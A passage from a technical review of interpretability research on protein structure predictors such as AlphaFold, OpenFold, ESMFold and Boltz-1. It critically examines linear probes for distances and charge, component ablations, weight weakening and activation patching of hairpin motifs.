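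Multidimensional scaling cannot recover handedness, because a protein and its mirror image have the same distances between residues. Natural alpha helices are right-handed, for example, and become left-handed in the mirror image. Khire and colleagues scored both mirror-image versions of each reconstruction and kept the better one, so their TM-scores cannot show whether the pair state distinguishes a protein from its mirror image.

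AlphaFold 2 predicts structures with the correct handedness. Jumper and colleagues attribute this mainly to their principal training loss, which compares atom positions as seen from each residue's own orientation and so penalises mirror images, unlike a loss on distances alone. The structure modules they fitted to each block output oriented residues, so each predicted structure has a definite handedness. But a module could produce a right-handed helix even if the trunk represented only that the stretch was helical, because nearly all the helices in the module's training data are right-handed. Neither experiment establishes whether the trunk itself represents handedness. A probe could test this by predicting a quantity that changes sign on reflection.

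### Distances and charge in three models

Lu and colleagues fitted a simpler probe to ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1,

$$\hat d_{ij} = w\cdot z_{ij} + b,$$

with one weight vector w for each block of each model and only one of the pair's two vectors as input. They trained on 400 proteins and tested on 200. Half of each set consisted of purely helical proteins and the other half of proteins with beta hairpins. The probes did poorly at block 0 in all three models, improved through the trunk, and levelled off at an R² of about 0.9 in late blocks.

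The low scores at block 0 differ from the 0.50 that Khire and colleagues found in OpenFold, probably because the two studies recorded the state at different points. Khire and colleagues recorded it after the block's updates. Lu and colleagues describe the pair state at block 0 as mostly positional embeddings, which suggests they recorded it before the updates.

Finding about 0.9 in all three models is informative because they differ so much: ESMFold uses no alignment, and Boltz-1's Pairformer has no seq2pair step. The choice of proteins limits the result, since the training and test sets share the same two structural types. Distances in a long helix are especially regular, as each residue adds about 1.5 Å along the axis, so the same probes might do less well on a broader sample.

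Probes for electric charge show the opposite trend late in the trunk. Lu and colleagues trained classifiers to tell from $z_{ij}$ whether residue i is positively charged (lysine, arginine or histidine) or negatively charged (aspartate or glutamate), using pairs at least four positions apart. Accuracy started near chance and rose over blocks 0 to 15 in ESMFold and OpenFold and blocks 0 to 3 in Boltz-1, where each model passes information from sequence to pairs. It declined somewhat from about block 35 in all three. In the single state, charge stayed easy to read throughout. One direction in ESMFold and OpenFold separated positive from negative residues with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.9 at block 0 and near 1.0 within ten blocks.

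Lu and colleagues suggest that the trunk gradually turns charge information into geometry, but the classifiers don't show that the pair state represents charge rather than amino-acid type. Because charge depends on type, a probe could pick out lysine, arginine and histidine even if the pair state recorded only the type. A useful control would be to train the same classifier on arbitrary groups of amino acids that are equally common. If it did as well on those groups, the pair state would be better described as encoding amino-acid type.

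### Contacts in the pair2seq bias

Unlike these probes, whose weights a researcher fitted, attention offers a way to study the trunk using weights that the network learned during its own training. Jumper and colleagues interpret some of AlphaFold's attention maps (grids of attention weights) in their supplementary information. But attention weights in the single state combine the pair2seq bias with the match between queries and keys, so a map does not isolate the pair state's contribution.

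At each block of ESMFold, Lu and colleagues measured how well the pair2seq bias alone separates pairs of residues in contact from all other pairs. It separated them cleanly in middle and late blocks. At block 32, the positive values of the bias, averaged over the attention heads, are concentrated where residues are in contact. The bias in OpenFold and its counterpart in Boltz-1 behaved the same way.

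This is stronger evidence than a fitted probe can give, because the bias enters the attention scores directly. The network therefore uses something in the pair state that tracks contacts.

The signal could partly reflect distance along the chain, since a bias that favoured close neighbours in the sequence would also score well. Testing how well it distinguishes contacts from non-contacts only among pairs more than, say, 24 positions apart in the sequence would remove this advantage.

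### Pair and single states in ESMFold

Liu and colleagues ran pilot probes on ESMFold before training their sparse autoencoders. For distances, they used 60,000 residue pairs from 500 proteins and tested on held-out proteins. A linear probe on the raw pair vector had an R² of 0.62 at block 24 and 0.67 at block 47. Probes could barely recover distances from any state with one vector per residue.

To test the single states fairly, Liu and colleagues gave the probe the vectors of both residues and their entry-by-entry product. The R² was −0.11 with vectors from the last layer of ESM-2 and −0.20 with vectors from layer 24. A negative R² means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average. This is a sign of overfitting, as the probe had 3 × 2,560 = 7,680 inputs for each pair, compared with 128 for the pair vector. Better-controlled fitting would have brought the score to about 0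 even if the inputs contained nothing useful, so these negative values do not rule out a weak signal.

The probe is also limited because it multiplies only matching entries of the two residue vectors. ESMFold's seq2pair step applies learned maps to the vectors before multiplying them, so it can combine any direction in one with any direction in the other. The results show that distance is far easier to read from the pair state, and that a simple linear read-out of two residue vectors does not recover it. They don't show how much spatial information a more flexible comparison of the two vectors would find.

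Liu and colleagues tracked two properties of individual residues from the last layer of ESM-2 through five blocks of the trunk. The signal for catalytic sites, the residues that carry out an enzyme's reaction, was strongest in ESM-2 and weakened with depth, while the signal for burial, or how far a residue lies from the protein's surface, grew. They conclude that the trunk gets information about function from the language model and computes geometry itself.

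The catalytic signal probably fades because ESMFold's training rewards accurate structures and does not directly reward retaining information about which residues are catalytic. The conclusion about burial is less secure, because when Liu and colleagues later added trunk features to a burial probe that already had the language model's states, the probe's score did not improve. The language model's states may already contain the information needed to predict burial. If so, the signal would grow because the trunk makes that information easier for a probe to read.

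### AlphaFold 3 at four checkpoints

Feldman and Skolnick probed AlphaFold 3 at four places for distances, contacts and several properties of single residues and whole proteins. They trained the probes on 320 proteins and tested them on another 80. For the numerical properties, they used ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights. The labels for distance, contacts, secondary structure, solvent exposure and burial came from experimental structures.

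| Property | State | Measure | Earliest value given | After the last pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Pair | R² | 0.311 (before the MSA module) | 0.474 |
| Contact below 8 Å | Pair | Balanced accuracy | 0.642 (before the MSA module) | 0.703 |
| Secondary structure | Single | Accuracy | 0.43 (after the MSA module) | 0.57 |
| Solvent exposure | Single | R² | 0.02 (after the MSA module) | 0.09 |
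| Burial | Single | R² | 0.05 (after the MSA module) | 0.15 |
| pTM | Pair, averaged over the protein | R² | 0.34 (before the MSA module) | 0.86 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on contacts and on non-contacts, so random guessing scores 0.5. Every property was easier to predict at the end of the network than at the beginning. The scores were about the same for proteins that resemble AlphaFold 3's training data and those that do not, so the probes provide no evidence that the internal states are better organised for familiar proteins.

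Feldman and Skolnick also compared what the two states contribute. For each residue they averaged its row of the pair state into one vector, then fitted probes to the single vector, the averaged pair vector, and both together. The pair state's own contribution is the gain from adding it to the single state,

$$U_{\text{pair}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{single}},$$

and the single state's contribution follows the same pattern with the roles reversed. Across pTM, TM-score, exposure, burial and secondary structure, the pair state contributed more than the single state. They conclude that the pair state is where AlphaFold 3 mainly represents geometry. That agrees with the results from ESMFold, even though averaging a row discards most of the detail about individual pairs.

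The result for pTM is hard to interpret. Feldman and Skolnick give an R² of 0.86 from the last pass, but later in the same paper they describe the states' power to predict pTM as low when the model has an alignment. They sensibly explain that nearly all the predictions were good (the mean TM-score was 0.94), which left little variation to predict. But the two statements cannot both describe the same probe on the same 400 proteins. Protein length, which correlates with the pooled pair state, could also account for part of the 0.86.

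### Why the distance scores disagree

The four studies report quite different scores for reading distances from late pair states.

| Study | Model | R² | Target distances | Numbers per pair | Trunk passes | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khire and colleagues | OpenFold | 0.93 | The model's own prediction | 256 | 1 | 552, all with accurate predictions |
| Lu and colleagues | ESMFold, OpenFold, Boltz-1 | About 0.9 | Alpha-carbon distances, source not given in the main text | 128 | 1 | 600, helical or with hairpins |
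| Liu and colleagues | ESMFold | 0.67 | Alpha-carbon distances | 128 | 4 | 500 |
| Feldman and Skolnick | AlphaFold 3 | 0.47 | Experimental structure | 128 | 10 | 400, not filtered by accuracy |

Feldman and Skolnick's methods suggest several reasons for their low score. One is that their probe targets the experimental distance, while the pair state leads to the model's own prediction, so the probe has to be wrong wherever that prediction is wrong. This effect is probably too small to explain a gap of more than 0.4, because AlphaFold 3 predicted most of these proteins well. If its distances were off by 2 Å on average, and the distances had a standard deviation of 10 Å, R² would fall by about 0.04. A few badly mispredicted proteins among the 80 in the test set could lower it somewhat further.

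Another difference is that Khire and colleagues gave their probe both vectors for each pair, while Feldman and Skolnick gave theirs only one. AlphaFold 3's distogram head adds the scores from the two vectors, so either one alone may contain only part of the information. But Lu and colleagues also used one vector and reached about 0.9, including in Boltz-1, which has the same type of architecture as AlphaFold 3.

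Differences in sampling explain little of the gap between the two results. Feldman and Skolnick drew pairs at random, which yields mostly distant ones, but Khire and colleagues scored every pair, and the complete set has the same mix. Up to 3,000 pairs from each of 320 proteins is also plenty of data for fitting 128 weights. The averaging method should, if anything, favour AlphaFold 3. Khire and colleagues computed R² within each protein and averaged the results, whereas pooling pairs from all proteins adds the differences in size between proteins to the total variation, which tends to raise R² for the same errors.

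Feldman and Skolnick report that small neural networks and boosted decision trees, which are more flexible probes, performed about as well as ridge regression. They still suggest that some properties may be present in a form that linear probes miss.

Probes on AlphaFold 3's single state predicted amino-acid type almost perfectly, but reached an R² of only 0.02 to 0.09 for solvent exposure. Amino-acid type is a partial guide to exposure, because charged residues such as lysine tend to lie on the surface and oily ones such as leucine tend to be buried. A probe that can recover the type should therefore be able to predict exposure to some extent. The poor scores are all for labels taken from experimental structures, while the probes for amino-acid type and pTM, which don't need those labels, did well. One possible cause is that residue numbering in the experimental files, which often omit disordered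 stretches, doesn't match positions in the model. Nothing in the paper confirms this. Repeating the probes on the same pairs with AlphaFold 3's own predicted coordinates as the target would test it, and would also directly measure how the choice of target affects the scores.

The two studies of ESMFold also report different R² values for late blocks of the same network, about 0.9 and 0.67, even though both used one vector per pair and a linear fit. The most obvious difference in method is the choice of proteins, since Lu and colleagues trained and tested on two structural types. Recycling is another, but extra passes should improve the pair state if they have any effect. Protein length could also matter, because longer proteins have more long distances and the distogram does little to train the trunk to represent those precisely. Until someone runs both probes on the same proteins, it is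 safer to compare blocks within a study than to compare R² values between studies.

### Whether the network uses what a probe finds

A probe may find a direction that later blocks do not use. To show that the network uses it, a researcher has to change the state along that direction and check whether the output structure changes as expected, as Lu and colleagues did with their distance direction.

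A falling score is also ambiguous. The charge signal may decline in late blocks because the trunk has erased the information, spread it over other pairs, or moved it into a form that a linear classifier can't read. Khire and colleagues similarly note about their plateau that a block can transform or redistribute structural information without making distances easier to decode. Their middle blocks might therefore be making important changes that the probes don't detect.

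What a decoder recovers depends on its capacity as well as on the state it reads. A linear probe on one pair's vectors can miss information that the state contains, while a sufficiently powerful decoder could fold the protein from the input sequence and alignment, and so produce a finished structure before the first block had run. The structure modules of Jumper and colleagues lie between these extremes. Both they and the linear probes indicate that many proteins have a recognisable fold well before the end of the trunk, which is more convincing than either result alone. One could train a structure module on the state that enters the first block and compare its score with those from later blocks to measure how much the module itself contributes.

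The choice of proteins also limits the OpenFold results. Khire and colleagues kept only proteins for which OpenFold's prediction had a TM-score above 0.7 against experiment. For these proteins the predicted and experimental structures are nearly the same, so a probe that predicts one also predicts the other. When OpenFold gets a protein wrong, its middle blocks might contain the correct fold and later ones lose it, or the trunk might represent the wrong fold from the start. Probing failed predictions for both the predicted and the experimental distances would distinguish these cases.

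## Switching off or altering parts of the network

Distance probes can measure whether the pair state obeys the triangle inequality more closely with each block. To find out whether the triangle operations are responsible, a researcher has to remove or damage them. Khire and colleagues did both in OpenFold. Other researchers have retrained a predictor without some of its components, or weakened the weights of a trained one.

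### Measuring violations of the triangle inequality

Khire and colleagues took the distances that their probes decoded after each block and checked every set of three residues. If the decoded sides of a triangle are a ≤ b ≤ c, its excess is

$$\delta = \max(c - a - b,\; 0).$$

Sides of 5, 6 and 14 Å cannot form a triangle, because the longest side exceeds the sum of the other two by 3 Å. To compare triangles of different sizes, Khire and colleagues divided each excess by the root mean square of the triangle's sides in OpenFold's final structure. If those sides were 5, 6 and 10 Å, their root mean square would be 7.3 Å and the normalised excess would be 3 / 7.3 = 0.41. The researchers then averaged over all triangles (about 4.5 million in a protein of 300 residues), including those with no excess.

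The average violation peaked at layers 6–10 (Khire and colleagues' term for blocks), fell to a trough at layers 20–22, peaked again at layers 30–34, and then declined. All four kinds of probe gave this pattern, though the rise after layer 20 was small with XGBoost. They counted a layer as a peak only if its average exceeded that of each of the five layers on either side, and they tested the difference across all 552 proteins. All 14 candidate peaks and troughs passed after correction for the number of tests.

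A probe can have a low violation score and still be inaccurate. One that predicted 20 Å for every pair would never violate the triangle inequality, since three equal sides always form a triangle. The first rise in violations, which happened while R² was improving, may have occurred because the probe's predictions became more varied and so had more opportunity to conflict. The second rise is harder to explain this way, because R² fell for every probe between layers 25 and 30 as violations increased.

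Any probe makes errors, and these alone will cause some violations. Khire and colleagues built two null models to estimate how many. For each protein, probe and layer, they sorted residue pairs into ten bins by their distance in OpenFold's final structure. Null A replaces each pair's error with a random draw from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the errors in that bin. Null B shuffles the actual errors among the pairs in the bin. Both then add the new errors to the final distances and score the result as before.

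Errors of the same size can leave a triangle valid or make it impossible, depending on their signs. Suppose a triangle's final sides are 5, 6 and 10 Å. If the probe overestimates each by 2 Å, the decoded sides are 7, 8 and 12 Å, which form a valid triangle. If the errors are instead −2, −2 and +2 Å, the decoded sides are 3, 4 and 12 Å, and the longest exceeds the sum of the other two by 5 Å.

At every layer and with every probe, the decoded distances had substantially fewer violations than either null, so the errors on a triangle's three sides are related. The triangle operations may reconcile these errors. A simpler possible explanation is that the pair vectors for (i, j) and (i, j + 1) are similar because residues j and j + 1 are neighbours, in which case a probe would make similar errors on both. Shuffling separates these similar errors and creates violations. The gap for the shared linear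 probe also narrowed, but did not close, when Khire and colleagues used finer bins.

The nulls also rose and fell across the layers, much like the decoded distances. A null preserves only the distribution of errors in each bin, so changes in that distribution alone could produce much of the trend. Khire and colleagues acknowledge that it is therefore unclear whether the network refines its geometry in two episodes, and they leave the causal test to future work.

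### Skipping components in OpenFold

Khire and colleagues did run ablations, though they measured the effect on the predicted structure and not on triangle violations. They bypassed one of three components at a time:

- the pair transition, a small feed-forward network that updates each pair vector separately
- the MSA transition, which does the same for each vector in the MSA representation
- the triangle operations, with attention and multiplication bypassed together

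Bypassing a component in a block means leaving out the update it would have added, while the rest of the network runs as usual. In the forward series, Khire and colleagues bypassed the component in block 0, then in blocks 0 and 1, and so on through the trunk. In the reverse series, they started with block 47 and worked backward. They scored each predicted structure against the experimental one.

Extending forward removal of the pair transition from layer 10 to layer 20 lowered the TM-score by about 0.7, roughly where triangle violations first fall. Forward removal of the triangle operations caused a sudden drop in the score at around layer 30, close to the start of the second decline in violations. Reverse removal of the MSA transition caused a large drop in the middle layers, where the distance probes level off.

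Khire and colleagues propose, based on these coincidences, that the Evoformer repeats a "match and correct" pattern. In the match step, the MSA side of the network retrieves and updates evolutionary information, and decoded distances become less consistent. In the correct step, the pair side makes them more consistent. They suggest that the pair transition makes the first correction and the triangle operations make the second.

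The first half of this proposal is incomplete because the pair transition processes one pair vector at a time, so it cannot compare the three sides of a triangle. The transition might make information gathered by other components more consistent, but the ablation does not show this.

Cumulative removal is also a poor way to find out which layers matter. Suppose OpenFold needed triangle operations in any 18 of its 48 blocks. Forward removal would then fail at block 30, because only 17 blocks would still have them, even though block 30 does nothing special. Reverse removal would fail at block 17. A drop at some layer in a cumulative series reflects the combined effect of everything removed so far.

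Removing the triangle operations also changes the input to later blocks. During training, block 30 always received a pair state that included contributions from the triangle operations in all 30 earlier blocks. Without those contributions, its input may be unlike any it received in training. The structure could then collapse because the triangle operations supply essential information, or because later blocks respond badly to unfamiliar input. Bypassing a component in a single block or a short run of blocks would reduce this problem. So would replacing each update with its average over many proteins, which keeps the state closer to its usual range. Lu and colleagues make a more targeted change when they freeze seq2pair during patching.

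A prediction that survives an ablation is easier to interpret than one that fails. The sudden drop in prediction quality near layer 30 implies that OpenFold's predictions held up reasonably well when only earlier layers lacked triangle operations. If so, the network does not depend heavily on these operations in the first half of the trunk, at least for proteins it normally predicts well. Measuring triangle violations in the ablated networks would test more directly whether the operations cause the late decline in violations. If they do, the decline should weaken or disappear when a researcher bypasses them only in the last 15 or so blocks.

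### Training a predictor without triangle attention

Khire and colleagues bypassed both triangle operations together, so their results don't show the separate effects of attention and multiplication. Ouyang-Zhang, Murugan and colleagues compared the two by training new models in *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need for Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025), where their aim was a faster predictor. Starting from Boltz-1, they removed triangle attention from the trunk, along with the Pairformer's updates to the single state. Each block of the resulting model, Pairmixer, has only incoming and outgoing triangle multiplication and a feed-forward network.

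They also retrained Boltz-1 on the same schedule and trained a Transformer baseline. After the MSA module, the baseline updates the single state and leaves the pair state alone, which is the reverse of what Pairmixer does. The table gives two measures of accuracy, lDDT and DockQ. lDDT is the quantity that pLDDT estimates, here on a scale from 0 to 1. DockQ measures how accurately a model predicts the interface between two proteins, and a score above 0.23 usually counts as acceptable.

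| Size and training | Removed from the Pairformer | lDDT | Share with DockQ above 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 blocks, short | Nothing | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| 12 blocks, short | Single-state updates | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| 12 blocks, short | Triangle attention | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 12 blocks, short | Triangle multiplication | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| 48 blocks, full | Nothing (Boltz-1) | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| 48 blocks, full | Triangle attention and single-state updates (Pairmixer) | 0.78 | 0.63 |
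| 48 blocks, full | All pair updates (Transformer) | 0.70 | 0.53 |

At full size, Pairmixer was about as accurate as Boltz-1 and took 269 GPU-days to train, compared with Boltz-1's 421. On inputs of 2,048 tokens, it ran four times as fast. The two models' lDDT scores differed by less than 5 points out of 100 on 89% of test structures, so they tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. Pairmixer did worse on interfaces in a second test set (0.52 against 0.64), but that set had only 14 complexes with interfaces to score.

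The diffusion module might hide defects in Pairmixer's pair state by correcting them. To check this, Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues compared distograms, which are predicted directly from the pair state. The most probable distance bin was correct for 74% of pairs in Boltz-1 and 73% in Pairmixer. But the Transformer baseline reached 72%, so this measure may not be sensitive enough to reveal important differences.

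These results do not fully support the claim in the paper's title. In the small models, removing attention and removing multiplication lowered lDDT by the same amount. Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues found that Pairmixer recovered the lost lDDT with more training, but they do not report an attention-only model trained for as long. The main reason to keep multiplication is that it takes less compute, as in AlphaFold 2, where either operation alone was enough for high accuracy.

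It is unclear how much accuracy depends on triangles. In another experiment with small models, Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues replaced triangle multiplication with a step that averages each row and column of the pair state and adds the averages back. This passes information between pairs but never combines two sides of a particular triangle. The lDDT fell only from 0.71 to 0.69. The share of interfaces with a DockQ above 0.49, a stricter standard, fell further, from 0.42 to 0.35. Triangle multiplication may therefore matter more for how chains fit together than for local structure, although the differences could partly reflect chance variation in training.

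Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues also tested triangle multiplication outside biology, on a task called Match3. The network receives 16 numbers between 0 and 63 and has to decide whether any three of them add up to a multiple of 64, as 10, 20 and 34 do. No pair of numbers is enough to settle the answer. They compared three tiny networks of about 1,000 parameters each:

- ordinary self-attention, which keeps one vector per number and compares numbers two at a time
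- third-order attention, which also keeps one vector per number but compares three at a time
- triangle multiplication, which keeps one vector per pair and combines pairs that share a third number

None of the three networks did well with very little data. With more data and more layers, ordinary attention lagged behind the other two, and triangle multiplication did best in shallow networks. This supports the idea that a pair state helps a network find three-way relations in few steps. But triangle attention was not tested on Match3, so the results provide no evidence that triangle multiplication is better than triangle attention. They also can't show that a trained structure predictor uses triangle multiplication to find three-way relations.

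### What a model can do without and what it uses

Pairmixer shows that a predictor can do without triangle attention if it is trained without it. Boltz-1 may still rely heavily on triangle attention, because Pairmixer's multiplication and feed-forward networks could have learned during training to do what triangle attention does in Boltz-1. Testing this would require bypassing only triangle attention in the trained Boltz-1, with the same caution about unfamiliar inputs as in OpenFold. Similarly, if a trained network performs much worse when a component is removed, a network trained without that component may still do as well as the original.

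Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues left out some of the terms in the triangle multiplication of a trained Pairmixer network. The term for a third residue k stayed in the sum for (i, j) only if they kept both pairs (i, k) and (j, k). Accuracy fell rapidly once they dropped more than 25% of pairs at random, but it hardly changed when they dropped the 75% of pairs with the smallest vectors in each row. Dropping that many pairs would leave only about one term in sixteen if the pairs kept in different rows were unrelated.

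The trained model therefore needs only a small share of the triangles, and it can identify them by the size of the pair vectors. Unfamiliar inputs are less of a worry here because the altered network kept working.

A third version kept only pairs whose residues were within a set number of places of each other. Accuracy began to fall with a limit of 512 places and fell substantially at 256. Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model uses long-range relations, but that is less certain, because the numbering runs through all the chains in a complex and the limit can also remove most of the relations between chains. Both pairs in a term of the triangle update must also be within the limit, so when the limit is 256, two residues more than 512 places apart receive no triangle update.

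### Weakening AlphaFold 2's weights

Mehta (2026), in *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, altered every component of a block at once, but only partially. The method, scaled Gaussian convolution, replaces each weight tensor W in the chosen Evoformer blocks with

$$W' = \lambda\, G_{\sigma}(W),$$

where $G_\sigma$ blends each weight with its neighbours in the tensor and λ multiplies the result by a number no greater than 1. A λ of 0 would remove the block's updates entirely. Most of the experiments use λ = 0.75 and σ = 0.30. At this σ the blending is slight, because the kernel gives a weight of 0.992 to the centre. Along one dimension, a value of 1 between two zeros becomes 0.744, compared with 0.75 from scaling alone.

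Scaling accounts for more than 99% of the squared change to the weights. But near the point where predictions begin to fail, at λ = 0.77, the blending still raised the largest average error from 4.6 to 6.1 Å. Mehta has no satisfactory explanation for this. One difficulty is that the order of hidden units in a neural network is arbitrary. Reordering them consistently leaves the network's output unchanged but gives each weight different neighbours to blend with.

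Mehta ran AlphaFold 2's weights in OpenFold and altered progressively more blocks, beginning at the start of the trunk. The main test protein was ubiquitin, which has 76 residues and a well-studied folding process. With between 4 and 20 blocks altered, the predicted structure differed from the crystal structure by 0.65–0.85 Å, about the same as the normal prediction. The error then rose to 3.9 Å with 30 blocks altered and 23 Å with 34. With 44 to 48 altered, it fell back to 3–5 Å. Altering blocks from the end of the trunk raised the error much less, to at most about 3.8 Å.

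These results affect how to interpret the cumulative ablations in OpenFold. Altering all 48 blocks was no worse than altering 34, so the error does not depend only on how much of the network was impaired. Mehta suggests that a mismatch between altered and unaltered blocks causes some of the damage. A result from early in the trunk is consistent with this. Altering blocks 0 to 2 raised the error to 17 Å, but altering block 3 as well restored the normal structure. A sharp drop in a cumulative series can therefore depend on where the alteration stops, as well as on what the altered blocks normally do.

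### What the weakened predictions show

Mehta argues that the damaged predictions reveal what AlphaFold 2's weights encode about how proteins move and unfold. The best evidence is the order in which ubiquitin loses its contacts. Mehta used the experimental literature to divide the contacts into three groups, then tried 192 combinations of λ and σ. In 84 of them, all three groups eventually lost at least half their contacts. The group that experiments identify as least stable always did so first. The folding nucleus, a hairpin packed against a helix, lasted longest in 67 of the 84 and tied with one other group in the other 17.

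The agreement across 84 settings shows that the order is reproducible, but the settings are small variations of one procedure on one protein. Three groups can fail in only six orders, so a match with experiment could easily be a coincidence. Densely packed contacts might also survive longer simply because many neighbouring pairs support them. Even if the match held for many proteins, it would not show whether the model had learned physics, because evolution tends to conserve the contacts that hold a fold together.

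Mehta also compared the variation in each residue's position between recycling passes with its movement in a molecular dynamics simulation, which calculates atoms' motions from physical forces. With 4 to 24 blocks altered, the correlation was 0.83–0.89, and much of it remained after controlling for how deeply each residue was buried, but the predicted variation was about 18 times too small. Altering a single block gave a correlation of 0.74, so a comparison with the unaltered network would help show how much of the correlation comes from weakening the weights.

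Mehta added random noise to the weights to test whether any change of the same size would have these effects. One control used white noise with the same total squared size as the original change in each tensor. The other kept the change's frequency spectrum but randomised its phases. The results of both depended strongly on the random seed. With five blocks altered by white noise, one seed produced a normal structure and another an error of 14 Å. White noise broke the protein chain in 80% of runs, with a median of 25 broken bonds. Scaled Gaussian convolution broke it in 18%, nearly always by stretching a single bond.

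The controls show that the gradual unfolding does not result from the size of the change. They are less informative about what the weights encode. Multiplying all the weights by 0.75 preserves their relative values, whereas noise disrupts them, so scaling should cause a gentler failure whatever the network had learned. A more demanding control would weaken the network in some other orderly way, such as by scaling down each block's final update, and check whether the contacts fail in the same order.

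Mehta also measured the lengths of the pair state's vectors under nine versions of the weights. After Mehta subtracted the average over those versions at each stage, a single direction explained 97% of the remaining variation, and the noise controls fell well outside the pattern. One dominant direction is unsurprising, because most of the versions differ mainly in how strongly or how widely they scale the weights. Mehta also fitted the pattern without the noise controls, which made them more likely to fall outside it.

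Results were less encouraging for two other proteins. One of them, KaiB, is a bacterial circadian clock protein that switches between two folds, but AlphaFold 2 predicts only one. Mehta generated 71,775 structures using all five of AlphaFold 2's released parameter sets. Only 31 had a TM-score above 0.5 against the missing fold, and none had its characteristic arrangement of strands. Weakening the weights further made the structures less similar to both folds. The model may have no representation of the second fold, or weakening the weights may not be a way to make it produce that fold.

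Alpha-synuclein is a disordered protein, meaning it has no single stable structure. The five parameter sets gave different shapes for it, with a variation in overall size of 14.6%, compared with 2.3% for ubiquitin. The shapes already differed before Mehta altered any weights. Together, the predictions covered the core of the range of shapes in molecular dynamics simulations, but pooling five models whose predictions differ makes broad coverage easier.

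In all the main experiments, Mehta also gave AlphaFold 2 much less evolutionary information than usual. Mehta limited the model's two alignment inputs to 64 sequences each, instead of the default 512 and 5,120, because a fuller alignment made the predictions less sensitive to changes in the weights. For ubiquitin, contacts were lost in the same order with limits of 32 and 128, but Mehta did not test the default limits. The work is a single-author preprint, and its claims about encoded motion rest mostly on ubiquitin, a protein whose structure and close relatives are common in AlphaFold 2's training data.

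## Replacing and steering internal states

Weakening or removing part of a network can show how much a prediction depends on that part, but reveals little about what information it carries. To find out, a researcher can replace an internal state with one from another protein, or push it in a chosen direction, and see whether the predicted structure changes as expected. Lu and colleagues first did this in ESMFold and later extended it to OpenFold and Boltz-1. In their account, all three trunks work in two stages. Early blocks write chemical information, such as charge, from the single state into the pair state. Late blocks develop distances and contacts in the pair state, which then determine the structure.

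### Transplanting a hairpin

In the main experiment, Lu and colleagues took a target protein with two helices joined by a short loop, and replaced the model's internal states for that region with those for a beta hairpin in a donor protein. The patch worked if the predicted structure had a hairpin there. They also ran the reverse experiment, with a helical donor and a hairpin target.

The targets were 100 helical proteins and 100 proteins with hairpins, all between 100 and 400 residues long. For each motif in a target, Lu and colleagues sampled ten donors from a pool of about 130,000 motifs, aligned each donor with the target motif and chose a window of 15 to 20 residues to replace. This gave about 10,000 patching experiments.

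They detected hairpins with DSSP, a program that assigns helices and strands from the hydrogen bonds in a structure. They counted two consecutive strands as a hairpin if each had at least two residues and the loop between them had no more than five. This definition is lenient, since four strand residues are enough. But the helical targets had no strand residues in their known structures, so even a small hairpin in one of them is a clear change.

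When Lu and colleagues patched both states in all 48 blocks, about 40% of the experiments (roughly 4,000) produced the donor's motif. The resulting structures were often poor. They had low pLDDT, some had clashing atoms or chain breaks, and inverse folding, which searches for a sequence that would fold into a given structure, failed to find sequences for them. The patches show what the network does with a transplanted state, but a real protein might not be able to adopt the resulting structures.

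For comparison, Lu and colleagues also put the donor's amino acids into the target's sequence and ran ESMFold as usual, which produced hairpins less often than patching. Patching has two advantages over changing the sequence. It uses vectors that ESM-2 computed from the whole donor protein, so they contain information about the rest of that protein. It also reimposes the donor's states at every block, whereas later blocks can override the effect of a changed sequence.

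Patching ESM-2 rarely worked, and Lu and colleagues conclude that ESMFold determines the structure in the trunk. The low success rate is puzzling because ESMFold computes each residue's starting single state from that residue's ESM-2 vectors alone. Patching every ESM-2 layer should therefore have nearly the same effect as patching the single state at the start of the trunk, which worked fairly often. Lu and colleagues describe patching 33 layers, but the version of ESM-2 in ESMFold has 36. If they left out the last three, attention in those layers could have mixed information from the rest of the target back into the patched window.

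They ran all these experiments with recycling off. In their tests, however, ESMFold's predictions for proteins of more than 100 residues kept changing over several recycles, and every target had at least 100 residues. The transplanted hairpins might therefore disappear after further passes through the trunk.

It is also unclear what a single-state patch replaces in the two models that use alignments. In OpenFold, the counterpart of ESMFold's single state is the first row of the MSA representation. Boltz-1 has a separate single state in its Pairformer, but its MSA module works on an MSA representation. Lu and colleagues say only that these models keep "analogous" sequence representations, so an OpenFold patch could cover the first row or every row. The difference could be large because OpenFold's outer product mean averages over all the aligned sequences. With 128 sequences, a patch to the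 first row would directly change only one term in that average. A patch to every row would also bring in the donor's evolutionary information.

### Early single-state patches and late pair-state patches

To find out when each state matters, Lu and colleagues patched only one state at one block in the roughly 4,000 cases where the full patch had worked. Single-state patches worked most often at block 0, where 40–45% succeeded in each of the three models, and had little effect after about block 7 in ESMFold. Pair-state patches began to work at about block 25 in ESMFold and OpenFold and worked most often near block 35, where around 20% succeeded in ESMFold.

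These percentages cover only cases that had already passed one test. If none of the excluded cases would have worked, the success rates across all 10,000 experiments are about 16% for single-state patches at block 0 and about 8% for pair-state patches at block 35. Selecting cases this way is reasonable for comparing blocks, but it makes an individual patch look more reliable than it is.

Between blocks 8 and 24, neither kind of patch worked well in ESMFold or OpenFold. Lu and colleagues attribute the failure of earlier pair-state patches to seq2pair, which keeps adding information about the target after the patch. In Boltz-1, whose Pairformer has no seq2pair step, pair-state patches worked across nearly the whole trunk, which supports this explanation.

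The window may therefore start at block 25 because that is when ESMFold and OpenFold stop overwriting the pair state, rather than when the pair state first represents geometry. The distance probes of Khire and colleagues also suggest that geometry appears earlier, since structures decoded from OpenFold's pair state already resembled the final fold by block 9. One could test the overwriting explanation by patching the pair state around block 15 and freezing seq2pair from then on. If the explanation is right, the patch should now work. Patching both states together at a middle block would test whether each patch fails because it conflicts with the state left unchanged.

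### How the single state changes the pair state

A single-state patch at block 0 can produce a hairpin only if its effects last through the trunk. To follow them, Lu and colleagues measured how far the target's pair state moves toward the donor's, using an interpolation coefficient:

$$\alpha = \frac{(z_{\text{patched}} - z_{\text{target}})\cdot(z_{\text{donor}} - z_{\text{target}})}{\lVert z_{\text{donor}} - z_{\text{target}}\rVert^2}.$$

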